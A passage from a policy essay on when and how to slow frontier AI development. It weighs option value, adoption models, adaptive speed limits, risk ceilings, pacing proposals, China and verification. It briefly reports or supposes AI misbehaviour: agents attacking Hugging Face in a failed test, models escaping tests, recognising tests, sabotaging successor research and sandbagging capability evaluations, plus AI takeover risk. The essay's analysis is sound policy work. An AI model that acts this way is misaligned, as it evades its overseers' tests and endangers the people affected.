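The first term is what she gets, on average, if she learns the facts and then picks the better use. The second is what she gets if she commits today to the use with the better average. Choosing after learning can't be worse on average, so option value is never negative. It is zero if she would make the same choice whatever she learned. Fisher stresses that a delay has value only if the planner learns something during it and is still free to act on what she learns.

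A positive option value is not yet a reason to wait, because the delay may cost more.

### A worked example

Imagine a technology that is worth 10 if it is safe and costs 100 if it is dangerous, with a 5% chance of danger. Going ahead now is worth

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.

Now suppose that waiting keeps only 80% of the value, because everything happens later. If the regulator learns for certain during the delay whether the technology is dangerous, she goes ahead only if it is safe, and waiting is worth 0.8 × 9.5 = 7.6. If she learns nothing, she goes ahead anyway and gets 0.8 × 4.5 = 3.6. The option value is the difference, 4.

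Real delays fall somewhere in between. Let q be the probability that waiting reveals a danger if there is one. Waiting is then worth 3.6 + 4q, which is more than 4.5 only if q is greater than 0.225. So the regulator should wait if she has a better than 22.5% chance of discovering an existing danger in time, and otherwise go ahead.

The result is sensitive to the chance of danger, as the following table shows.

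| Chance of danger | Value of going ahead now | Value of waiting with perfect learning | Waiting pays if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | 7.92 | never pays |
| 2% | 7.8 | 7.84 | 97.5% |
| 5% | 4.5 | 7.6 | 22.5% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 7.36 | 3.75% |

Above about 9.1%, going ahead now is worse than abandoning the technology, but waiting can still be better than both. At 10%, for instance, a delay is worth more than a permanent ban if q is above 10%, because the regulator may find no danger and become confident enough to proceed.

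A legislator who considers option value therefore still has to take a position in the dispute over probabilities. If she accepts a very low estimate of the danger, even a perfect investigation may not justify the delay. She also has to estimate q, which the surveys of AI researchers don't measure. She needs to learn much less from a delay that sacrifices less value. If waiting kept 95% of the value instead of 80%, it would be worthwhile at a 5% probability of danger once q exceeded about 4.7%.

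### When expected learning justifies precaution

The regulator in the example can only say yes or no, and she averages gains and losses. But many policies are a matter of degree, and most people dislike risk. Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich examined this more general case in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (2000). In their model, a society consumes a product whose accumulated use may prove harmful, and scientists will know more about the harm later. They asked whether expecting this knowledge should make the society consume less today.

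Expecting to learn more about a danger has two opposing effects on how much precaution people should take now. If they consume less now, they will have more room to respond to whatever scientists find. But if they expect to be able to respond, they also have less to fear from the future, which is a reason to give up less today. For a standard class of preferences, Gollier, Jullien and Treich found that expected learning justifies more precaution exactly when prudence is greater than twice risk aversion.

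Risk aversion and prudence are properties of the utility function u, which gives the welfare people get from consumption. Risk aversion, −u″/u′, measures how much they dislike a gamble. Prudence, −u‴/u″, measures how strongly an uncertain future makes them save. In the form economists use most often, a single number γ determines both. At consumption c, risk aversion is γ/c and prudence is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition that prudence exceed twice risk aversion becomes γ + 1 > 2γ, or γ < 1. Economists often assume values above 1, in which case better science in the future would be a reason for somewhat less caution now.

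*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, is more favourable to waiting. It reports that irreversibility justifies delay in more cases than economists had recognised, though not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. Such people have a high γ in the standard utility function, so the two results are consistent.

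For AI, this matters most for policies that vary by degree, such as a cap on how fast companies may scale up their models. The decision whether to allow a particular training run is closer to Henry's road, which a government either builds or doesn't.

### Gradual adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applied this reasoning to an economy with many sectors. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a "disaster", meaning that it turns out to have many harmful uses. If so, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, so they continue to suffer damage. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage grows with the technology's abilities, since a better text generator also writes better disinformation.

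In their model, society learns only by the passage of time. The longer it goes without a disaster, the less likely one is ever to come. If μ is the current probability that the technology is of the disastrous kind, and λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if so, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ). Their numerical example starts at μ = 20% and assumes that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%.

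A sector should switch to the new technology once its gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with that technology after a disaster. Sectors with little potential for damage therefore go first, and the others follow as μ falls. The best path of adoption usually starts slowly and speeds up. In the numerical example, half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

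If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. Permanent damage grows along with the technology, so faster growth means a worse disaster. A short delay also matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

The 60 years should not be taken as a forecast, because the result depends heavily on the interest rate. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4% a year, so permanent damage that grows at 3.8% hardly shrinks in present value. In their formula, raising the growth rate from 2.6% to 3.8% makes that damage count seven times as much. They also find that when the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt faster.

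The more robust result is that companies left to themselves will adopt AI too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of a social media platform that profits from AI-generated disinformation while democracy suffers. A single tax on all uses of AI would slow adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting low-damage sectors adopt freely while the government bars adoption in dangerous ones until the technology has proved fairly safe. They call this a regulatory sandbox, although it covers whole sectors rather than a small trial.

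Acemoglu and Lensman studied the use of AI, whereas a pause or a training cap limits its development. They also left out extinction, since the society in their model survives the disaster and keeps producing. They assumed that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology.

### When people learn only from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions this last assumption. He calls learning without use "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which a harm becomes visible only once people use the technology. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his work for general readers, gives the example of workers being replaced, since it is hard to find out in a laboratory whether employers will dismiss their accountants.

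In the first period of Gans's two-period model, the regulator decides what share x of the possible uses to allow. If the technology is harmful, she finds out with probability x, so she is certain to learn the truth if she allows every use and learns nothing if she allows none. In the second period she can stop further adoption, but she can undo what she has already allowed only if adoption is reversible.

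The invented technology shows how much depends on these assumptions. It yields a gain of 10 per period if safe and a loss of 100 per period if dangerous, and the second period counts for 80% as much as the first. The table gives the best share of adoption in the first period according to Gans's equations. For comparison, the last column assumes that laboratory tests find half of all dangers.

| Chance of danger | No learning possible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
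|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 100% | 100% | about 70% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 100% | about 44% | 0% |

When the regulator can learn only from use and can reverse her decision, she should allow everything at once. This holds even at a 10% chance of danger, where she would reject the technology if she had nothing to learn, because any harm would last only one period before she found out and reversed course. When adoption is irreversible, she allows only part of it at a 7% chance of danger, but she still allows some use at 10% because a limited trial may reveal that the technology is safe. When she can learn from lab tests, she waits in both cases and adopts fully later if the tests find no danger.

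Gans therefore concludes that a pessimistic regulator who can learn only from experience has a reason to speed up, contrary to the usual advice. He adds that the more a government can do to limit damage afterwards, for example by retraining workers who lose their jobs, the less it needs to learn in advance.

His argument is strong for the harms he has in mind: job losses, misinformation and attacks on computers, versions of which people have dealt with before. He sets extinction aside as a concern about future systems. That limits the argument a great deal, because his regulator has to survive the first period to use what she has learned. If the first sign of danger were a successful AI takeover, learning by doing would be worthless.

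### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

People can learn about AI by waiting or by building it, and *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In the model, a company chooses at each date how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up may reveal a danger but also exposes society to it. Waiting exposes society to nothing new and may reveal side effects that take years to appear, but it postpones the benefits of scaling up.

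The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because others suffer part of the harm or because the company captures an unusually large share of the gains. The regulator doesn't know exactly how much more willing it is, or what it has learned privately.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may have scaled up by each date. The regulator moves the cap as evidence comes in. For example, she might let companies double their training runs every year, but freeze the cap if a model escapes during a test. To set the cap, she works out how fast she would go if she ran development herself with only public information.

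They prove that no other policy offers a better worst-case guarantee. If the company knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no policy can do better than the regulator steering the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than her own result. If the company has private information and goes more slowly than the cap allows, its reason for holding back is good enough for society too, because the company likes risk more than society does. Society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had been in charge.

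A regulator may announce a policy today and want to change it in two years, and companies that expect this will act accordingly. The other main result addresses this problem. Of the policies with the best guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to replace, provided the number of possible technology levels is finite. This is an advantage over a fixed-length pause, which governments might drop or extend under pressure. The regulator still needs the power to enforce the limit, which the proof assumes she has.

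The guarantee protects the regulator against her ignorance of the company, not of the danger, so this is not maximin, despite the phrase "worst case". She still needs a starting probability that the technology is dangerous, and the cap depends on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say where the limit for AI should be, or who should set it.

### Whether use teaches more than waiting

Supporters of continued AI development can extend Gans's argument by saying that the world has learned about AI almost entirely by building it. Koh and Sanguanmoo partly agree, writing that the 2023 call for a pause "seems premature" in hindsight because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and further scaling has taught people a great deal. They published this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes the record of harmless scaling less reassuring, though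 it doesn't prove them wrong about 2023.

People also learned a lot from the attack, and they did so through a test that went wrong rather than by waiting or by selling the system to customers. This kind of testing lies between Gans's two types of learning because it can cause harm, which laboratory research in his model does not. A regulator who wants to learn about loss of control therefore needs tests of strong models under tight containment. Broad public use would add much less, though it might well be the best way to learn how AI affects schools.

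Regulators also learn nothing just by waiting. If researchers had neither access to the models nor money for tests during a pause, q would be close to zero, and the regulator in the example would lose 0.9 and gain almost nothing. At the speed of learning that Acemoglu and Lensman assume, a dangerous technology would have about a 22% chance of being found dangerous within five years, just short of the 22.5% the example requires.

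During a pause in development, people would keep learning from the models they already use. The objection is therefore stronger against limits on release than against limits on training.

### Benefits that never come back

Delay can also cause irreversible losses, as when people die before a treatment arrives. Arrow and Fisher's planner can build next year what she doesn't build today, but people still lose the benefits they would have had during that year. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis makes the related point that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible, as when people have invested in fishing boats that they can't use for anything else.

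Waiting can still be worthwhile despite these losses, but the calculation should include them. In the example, they lower the share of the value that survives the delay, which was set at 80%. If only 60% survived, waiting would be worthwhile when q exceeded 60%. If less than about 47% survived, waiting would not be worthwhile even with perfect learning. Advocates of a pause who call the loss of benefits temporary are in effect assuming that this share is close to 100%, and they should defend that assumption.

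The calculation changes more if a delay closes off a choice, because option value favours waiting only when going ahead closes off more than waiting does. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post on how people use the concept, points out that waiting sometimes means missing a window of opportunity. If a country pauses its AI industry for three years, a rival may take the lead and refuse to negotiate. The country's government could then still choose whether to build AI, but not how the rest of the world builds it.

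Extinction is clearly harder to reverse than falling behind, since a country that has fallen behind still has some choices left. But a delay makes extinction less likely only if someone uses what is learned, or if the technology becomes safer in the meantime, for instance through safety research. According to the post, reversibility is also a matter of degree. This applies to AI, where a company can quickly withdraw a model from its website, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

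### What today's models reveal about later ones

The most serious problem with a long wait is that the feared danger comes mostly from models that do not exist yet. A regulator could study current models for five years, find them harmless, and still know little about a much more capable model. Amodei raised this objection to the pause proposed in 2023.

In the example, the objection lowers q. Suppose that a year of tests would find 30% of the dangers in the models under study, but only half of these findings apply to the next generation. Then q is 15% for the models that matter, and waiting is no longer worth the delay. If models can recognise when someone is testing them, q is lower still.

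It also makes years without a disaster less reassuring. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society becomes more confident with each such year, at the same rate whatever the technology can do. If the danger comes only with greater abilities, a safe year with weak models should reassure people less. If each year counted for only half as much, the initial 20% probability of danger would fall to about 13% after two decades instead of 8%. Adoption should then be even slower than they recommend, although society would also learn less from the delay.

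Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows what people learn by waiting to depend on what they learn by scaling up. For example, researchers studying a stronger AI system may discover that an odd result from an older one was an early warning, which nobody could have recognised at the time. Koh and Sanguanmoo also do not rank a long study of a weak system against a brief look at a strong one, because each may reveal something that the other does not.

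Protective knowledge may go out of date as well. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory whose safety research keeps protecting its later, stronger systems. He acknowledges that his results depend on how well this knowledge carries over to new systems. If it loses value as systems change, he can say less precisely how productive safety research must be for a regulator to limit both danger and delay.

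All this favours several shorter delays over one long one. A regulator would let companies take a limited step, have outsiders test the result, and allow the next step only once she could use the test results to answer questions she had set in advance. She might learn more about the next danger from three months with a somewhat stronger model than from two years with the current one. But the company would also have moved closer to that danger, and if a single step could be fatal, she would have to rely on what she can learn from weaker models.

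## What a slowdown would buy and what it would cost

A slowdown in AI development could be useful even if nobody learned how dangerous AI is, provided that researchers spent the time making AI safer. Similarly, closing an old bridge for a month gives a repair crew time to strengthen it, as well as giving an inspector time to check whether it is sound. Whether a slowdown is worthwhile depends on how much safer researchers can make AI in a month, which nobody has measured, and on what people lose in the meantime.

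### Amodei's case for more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei writes that the question about slowing down was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He saw no good answer in 2023, because that year's models could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares working on the dangers of AI with those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

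By September 2026 models were misbehaving in ways researchers could study, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities, and spent it on alignment, they could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time to improve the companies' operations and to work on alignment, testing, and interpretability, the science of understanding what happens inside a model. In November Amodei outlined the laws he wants.

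His argument requires that today's models resemble the dangerous ones closely enough for lessons to carry over. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence of that resemblance, since he fears a similar swarm with greater abilities. His argument also requires researchers to turn the lessons into protection quickly, which he believes they can do, though he gives no estimate. His comparison with bacteria could also be used against him, since somebody in 2029 may say that the models of 2026 were bacteria too.

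### Four ways to slow the frontier

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. About a week later, the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposes four measures the United States could adopt by itself. The group calls them tentative and would start with the simplest.

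The simplest option is a pause. The government would require companies to use all their computing power for inference, which means running existing models for customers. Auditors could check this fairly easily, and companies could not do any frontier training. But they could stockpile data for later training, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply. The group sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can manage something better.

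The second measure sets minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee would check the shares, but they would struggle to tell safety research from capability research because most research is a mixture of the two. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used its safety share to improve its products would then pay for the work and give the results to its competitors. But a company that must publish may keep its best code out of its safety experiments, which would then reveal less about its strongest models. So the group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5% and raising it once the arrangement works.

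Companies could also get around the customer share, and the proposal bans two ways of doing so. A company may not let an outside firm generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, and it may not train on its customers' conversations.

Under the third measure, companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would prevent the newest model from helping to build its successor, or from sabotaging the research so that the successor shares its goals. The rule would slow research most if AI were improving very fast, because a nine-month-old model would then be far behind the frontier. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself therefore have less reason to object to this rule than to the others. Auditors would have to judge which of a model's activities count as AI research.

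The fourth measure is a cap on danger. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe over a given period, and the government would keep that chance below a limit such as 1% per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best option if the government does it well. A cap on danger slows development when the danger is greatest, whereas fixed shares slow it mostly while models are fairly weak. The cap also rewards a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design, or for shutting down a model that it catches misbehaving.

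But the cap would depend on the assessors' judgment. The group points out that METR's existing risk report doesn't contain the kind of numerical estimates the cap needs. Companies would press assessors to call their models safe, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it dislikes. Cheating is easier to prove with computing shares than with a risk cap.

To illustrate the cap, the group imagines that assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development runs at full speed, and at around 40% under the cap, with the United States still ahead of China. It offers these numbers "for the sake of example", not as findings. It also admits that the limit is enormously high. By comparison, American regulators allow aircraft at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

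### How monthly dangers add up

A hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To find the danger over a longer period, add up the monthly hazards to get a total H. The probability of catastrophe is then

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. Three companies at 1% each for 17 months give H = 0.51 and a probability of 40%, as in the example above. If the slowdown stretched development to 30 months at the same monthly hazard, H would be 0.9 and the probability 59%. A monthly cap therefore limits the total danger only if the dangerous period is short or the hazard stays well below the cap.

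Slowing down can even increase the danger. Gan uses a distinction from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given ability, and it builds up with every month of use. Step hazard comes from training a new, more powerful model that nobody understands yet, and it depends on how much more capable that model is, not on how long the training takes.

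Suppose a company makes ten improvements, each with a step hazard of 0.02, and operating its models has a state hazard of 0.01 a month. If it finishes in 18 months, H is 0.20 + 0.18 = 0.38, and the probability of catastrophe is 32%. If it takes 30 months to make the same improvements, H is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, and the probability rises to 39% because the company operates its models for 12 months longer.

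Suppose it waits a year before the first improvement, and researchers use the year to halve every later hazard. The wait adds 0.12 to the total hazard, but the later hazard falls from 0.38 to 0.19, so the probability drops to 27%. For safety alone, the wait is worthwhile if the research removes at least 32% of the later hazard.

One exception is a one-year pause early on, which Gan calculates could reduce the danger slightly, from 75% to about 70%, even if safety research achieved nothing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the company afterwards spends less time at each of the most dangerous levels of ability. This assumes that a hurried step is no more dangerous than a slow one, which is doubtful because haste leaves less time for testing. If safety research achieved nothing, the computing shares would raise the danger by 5 percentage points, and the lag on research models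 would raise it by 17.

### How productive safety research must be

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a regulator can cap the monthly risk of catastrophe while delaying each level of AI ability by no more than a year, so that a rival cannot overtake. Gan models the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that beats top human experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, because progress is slow at first and then very fast.

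The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which protects all later models. The hazard is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × e^(−S),

so each time S grows by about 0.69, the hazard halves. The calculation then has five steps.

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough for a catastrophe to arrive after 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Research has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 57, which takes 5.8 halvings.
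2. With the usual 5% of computing power, safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard each month. Putting all the computing power into it makes it only 2.74 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.9 months.
3. The 5.8 halvings therefore take about 17 months.
4. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the year of permitted delay.
5. Since 17.2 divided by 30 is 0.57, safety research must be at least 0.57 times as productive as assumed.

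If it is less productive, no rule can satisfy both promises. The 0.57 is only a minimum, because a company that put everything into safety for 30 months would never build the final model. Gan's workable plan needs 0.69. Under that plan, the company does only safety research for the first year, then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so work that would have taken half of it takes an eighth, and the rest can go to more safety research or to customers.

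The table compares this plan with two cheaper ones. Productivity of 1 means that research is as productive as assumed.

| Plan | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Chance of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | breaks the ceiling | 75% | none | none |
| One year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 8% at productivity 0.69, 2% at 1 | 13% | all |
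| One year of safety research, then the usual 5% | 1.08 | 9% at 1 | 4.7% | 51% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% | 1 | 8% at 1 | 4.1% | 52% |

The first plan reduces the danger slightly more than the drop from 75% to 8% suggests. The 75% figure is for full research productivity, and at a productivity of 0.69 a company going at full speed would face a danger above 75%.

The loss is only 13%, even though customers get nothing for 30 months, because strong models and abundant computing power make the later services much more valuable than the early ones. If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, customers would wait four years and lose 43% of five-year services. A company also probably could not survive 30 months without income. The last plan in the table leaves customers 39% of the computing power once development resumes, but has no margin if research is less productive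 than assumed.

### What Gan's result depends on

The paper is a preprint from November 2026. Its inputs are judgments, mostly the AI Futures Project's, as Gan acknowledges. He also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped derive the algebra and write the code, which he then checked.

The productivity of safety research is the model's weakest input. Gan treats the fall from 75% to 40% as the result of a one-year pause at the start, then calculates how productive research would have to be to cause it, which gives the 8.3% a month. So the model can't be evidence that a year of delay would help a great deal, because Gan assumed this to build it. It is more useful for showing how a policy fares if the assumption is wrong.

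If research is half as productive as assumed, a company that slows down to stay under the ceiling finishes about 25 months late. If research is a quarter as productive, the company finishes more than four years late, and the ceiling makes a catastrophe 20 percentage points more likely than at full speed, because the company spends years operating models just below the limit. A one-year pause that redirects the freed computing power to safety still lowers the danger by about 21 points, and the minimum shares lower it by 15. A regulator who sets a ceiling knows the monthly danger but not the delay, whereas with a pause or fixed shares she knows the delay but has to hope that the research succeeds. If she fears a rival and doubts the research, a pause or fixed shares would be safer than a ceiling.

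The calculation also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. If half of it became useless along the way, the plan that needed 0.69 would need 1.07. This difference quantifies Amodei's worry about bacteria.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the delay to come late, when stronger models can help with safety research. In Gan's scenario, a pause with safety research works best at the start, where it reduces the danger from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive along the way, the best starting date moves to month nine, but waiting gains only about three percentage points. A pause late in the process does harm, because the company then holds a very dangerous model during the pause and there is little left to protect.

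Most estimates of the danger are far below 75%. Gan repeated the calculation for 25%, 10% and 5%, and the required productivities did not change, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion. But the plan is harder to justify at lower estimates. At 5%, it would remove at most five percentage points of danger for the same loss of services.

### Lost income and lost lives

Gan reports danger and lost services separately, without converting one into the other, and cites two papers by the economist Charles Jones on this tradeoff. *The AI Dilemma* (2024) asks how much existential risk is worth accepting for the growth AI may bring, and *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) asks how much to spend on reducing that risk.

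The risk of death worth accepting in exchange for AI depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times richer, and that people value a year of life at five times a year's income. Call the value of a year at today's income 5. If welfare grows with the logarithm of income, a year at ten times the income is worth 5 + ln 10, or 7.3. Someone making a permanent choice between having AI and not having it should then accept up to a 32% chance of dying from it, because 1 − 5/7.3 = 0.32. If extra income loses its value faster (γ = 2 in the utility function economists often use), a year at ten times the income is worth only 5.9 and the limit falls to 15%.

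A slowdown differs from the one-off choice because people still get the technology, but later. Someone with 40 years to live who waits one year gives up 2.3 units of welfare and still expects 39 years worth about 285 units. The wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least about 0.8 percentage points, or 0.4 with γ = 2. A short delay that reduces the risk by this much is therefore worthwhile even if a much higher risk would be acceptable in the one-off choice.

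Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should be willing to gamble even more, and that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. A company with a better safety method may use it to move faster.

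The main argument against a long delay is that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could save people who would otherwise die in the meantime. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, namely ageing and disease. He adopts a "person-affecting" view, which here means counting only the interests of people already alive, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

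Suppose a person has 40 years left, and a successful superintelligence would give her 1,000 but a failed one would kill her. Launching it at once raises her expected lifespan as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 96%. In Bostrom's simplest model, the limit is 97%. He does not call that risk acceptable, and his later models account for the fact that people may value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth.

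But even on this view, a year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk slightly. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the delay benefits people now alive, on average, if it lowers that chance below about 9.3%. A safety programme only a quarter as effective as the AI Futures Project imagines would lower it to about 8.8%, which is more than enough. If the programme achieved nothing, those 60 million people would have missed the cure without making anyone else safer.

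So the disagreement is largely about when safety research is productive, and Bostrom favours some delay. For many of his cases, he recommends reaching general AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", quoted in Marginal Revolution's 2026 blog post *Optimal timing for superintelligence*). During that pause, a company would do its safety research on the system it is about to release. In Gan's scenario that is the worst moment to stop, because the finished model is already running.

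The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it leaves out the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk. On that view, the loss from extinction includes all the generations that would have followed, so almost any reduction in the danger would justify a year's delay. In a discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. Legislators who quote his conclusion should also quote this reservation.

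In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper an argument for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. This is a little unfair, since the paper's author wants a pause before deployment. But Häggström, who is 58, fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, which shows that someone can care about people now alive and still want to slow down.

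### The lead over China

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Its reason is that Chinese companies make much of their progress by training on the answers of American models (distillation) and by using American algorithms. Gan's one-year deadline comes from this guess.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down might not shrink America's lead over China. Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy, and American companies could use the time to improve their security, which cannot yet keep out a determined state. A company that raced to a superhuman model might have it stolen almost immediately. This is a good reason to combine pacing with better security, but it doesn't show that the lead would survive a delay of several years.

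Amodei does not want a slowdown that would let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, The Indian Express reports. He backs limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that he asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The piece draws on a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two countries decide whether to race. In one situation, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, this situation ends if the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

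If the model is right, showing Chinese officials how the Hugging Face attack happened might do more for a lasting agreement than any export ban. But chip controls may be enough for a delay of only a year, since they only have to make the sprint take longer than a year.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he has demonstrated it. He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. The answers affect the deadline. If falling three months behind would change little, the regulator can delay for more than a year. Bauschard also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI so powerful that a short lead decides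 everything.

The US and Chinese governments both opposed a slowdown at first. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump refused one, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### Evasion and measurement

A regulator has to be able to tell whether companies are slowing down. In *ModelTalk*, on the podcast ChinaTalk, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*, a November 2026 newsletter, that OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text during pretraining. But a company could keep perplexity steady and still make its models more capable in later training.

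Companies might also train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and by having AI auditors review the company's research.

Limits expressed as a percentage weaken with time. If a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 50% to 5%, but its total computing power doubles every six months, capability research will have as much after 20 months as it had before the cut. The company could shorten that time by buying more chips. A regulator who wants a lasting slowdown has to keep lowering the percentage or limit the total.

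Checking whether another country is complying is harder still. The New Indian Express notes that the test ban treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. An agreement with China would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings or monitoring devices on the machines, which neither country has yet accepted.

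Computing power also piles up during a slowdown. If an agreement then collapsed, companies could use all of it at once and develop AI faster than if there had been no agreement. To guard against this, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes that countries be able to destroy one another's computing power if the deal breaks down.

### The case for a full stop

Some people who accept all this conclude that pacing is too weak. The plans above aim to hold the chance of catastrophe to 40%, or 8% on favourable assumptions, and no government would license a power station or an airliner with that much risk. Gan's result also supports their view. If a regulator cannot rule out that safety research is almost useless, she can still guarantee that nobody builds the final model, but she cannot guarantee any strict ceiling on the risk once companies build it, however slowly they proceed.

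In *AI #196* Mowshowitz also raises an objection to superintelligence that safety research would not answer. He asks how people who build very powerful AIs will avoid handing power over to them. If they can avoid it only by doing something even worse, he writes, perhaps they should not build those AIs. People could end up handing over power even to obedient AIs, because a general whose rival lets AI command an army has to do the same or lose, and an executive faces similar pressure. Reviewing Amodei's second essay, Mowshowitz calls the safety standards that Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate", and he thinks that spreading them does not justify racing to superintelligence.

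Gan does not study a permanent stop, but his numbers make one look attractive. His first model, which automates software engineering, has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month. If development ended there and safety research continued at its usual pace, the hazard would shrink quickly and add up to about 0.027 over all future time, which means a chance of catastrophe below 3%. If the research achieved nothing, that chance would reach 25% after ten years. Anyone that pessimistic about safety research should want to stop sooner, with a weaker model.

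A stop would be easier to check than a set of percentages, because inspectors would only need to establish that nobody is training a frontier model. But every country with enough chips would have to take part for as long as it lasted. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States stopped alone, China would catch up in about a year, and the United States would then have to start again or accept second place. The project thinks an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. Without preparation, though, each government might have to switch off most of its country's AI chips, including many that serve customers.

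A permanent stop would also be a serious loss on both moral views above. Today's models would still help doctors and scientists, but people now alive and all later generations would lose whatever only a stronger model could discover. That is a reason to let a stop end when someone can show that it is safe to resume development. Supporters of such a stop then have to say who would judge the evidence and what evidence would be enough.

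## When to be cautious about regulation itself

A government that wants to slow AI development needs laws and officials to apply them. Nobody can be sure what effects either the laws or the technology will have. A legislator who fears AI may therefore have good reasons to vote against a particular bill, or to prefer passing it later.

### How early rules go wrong

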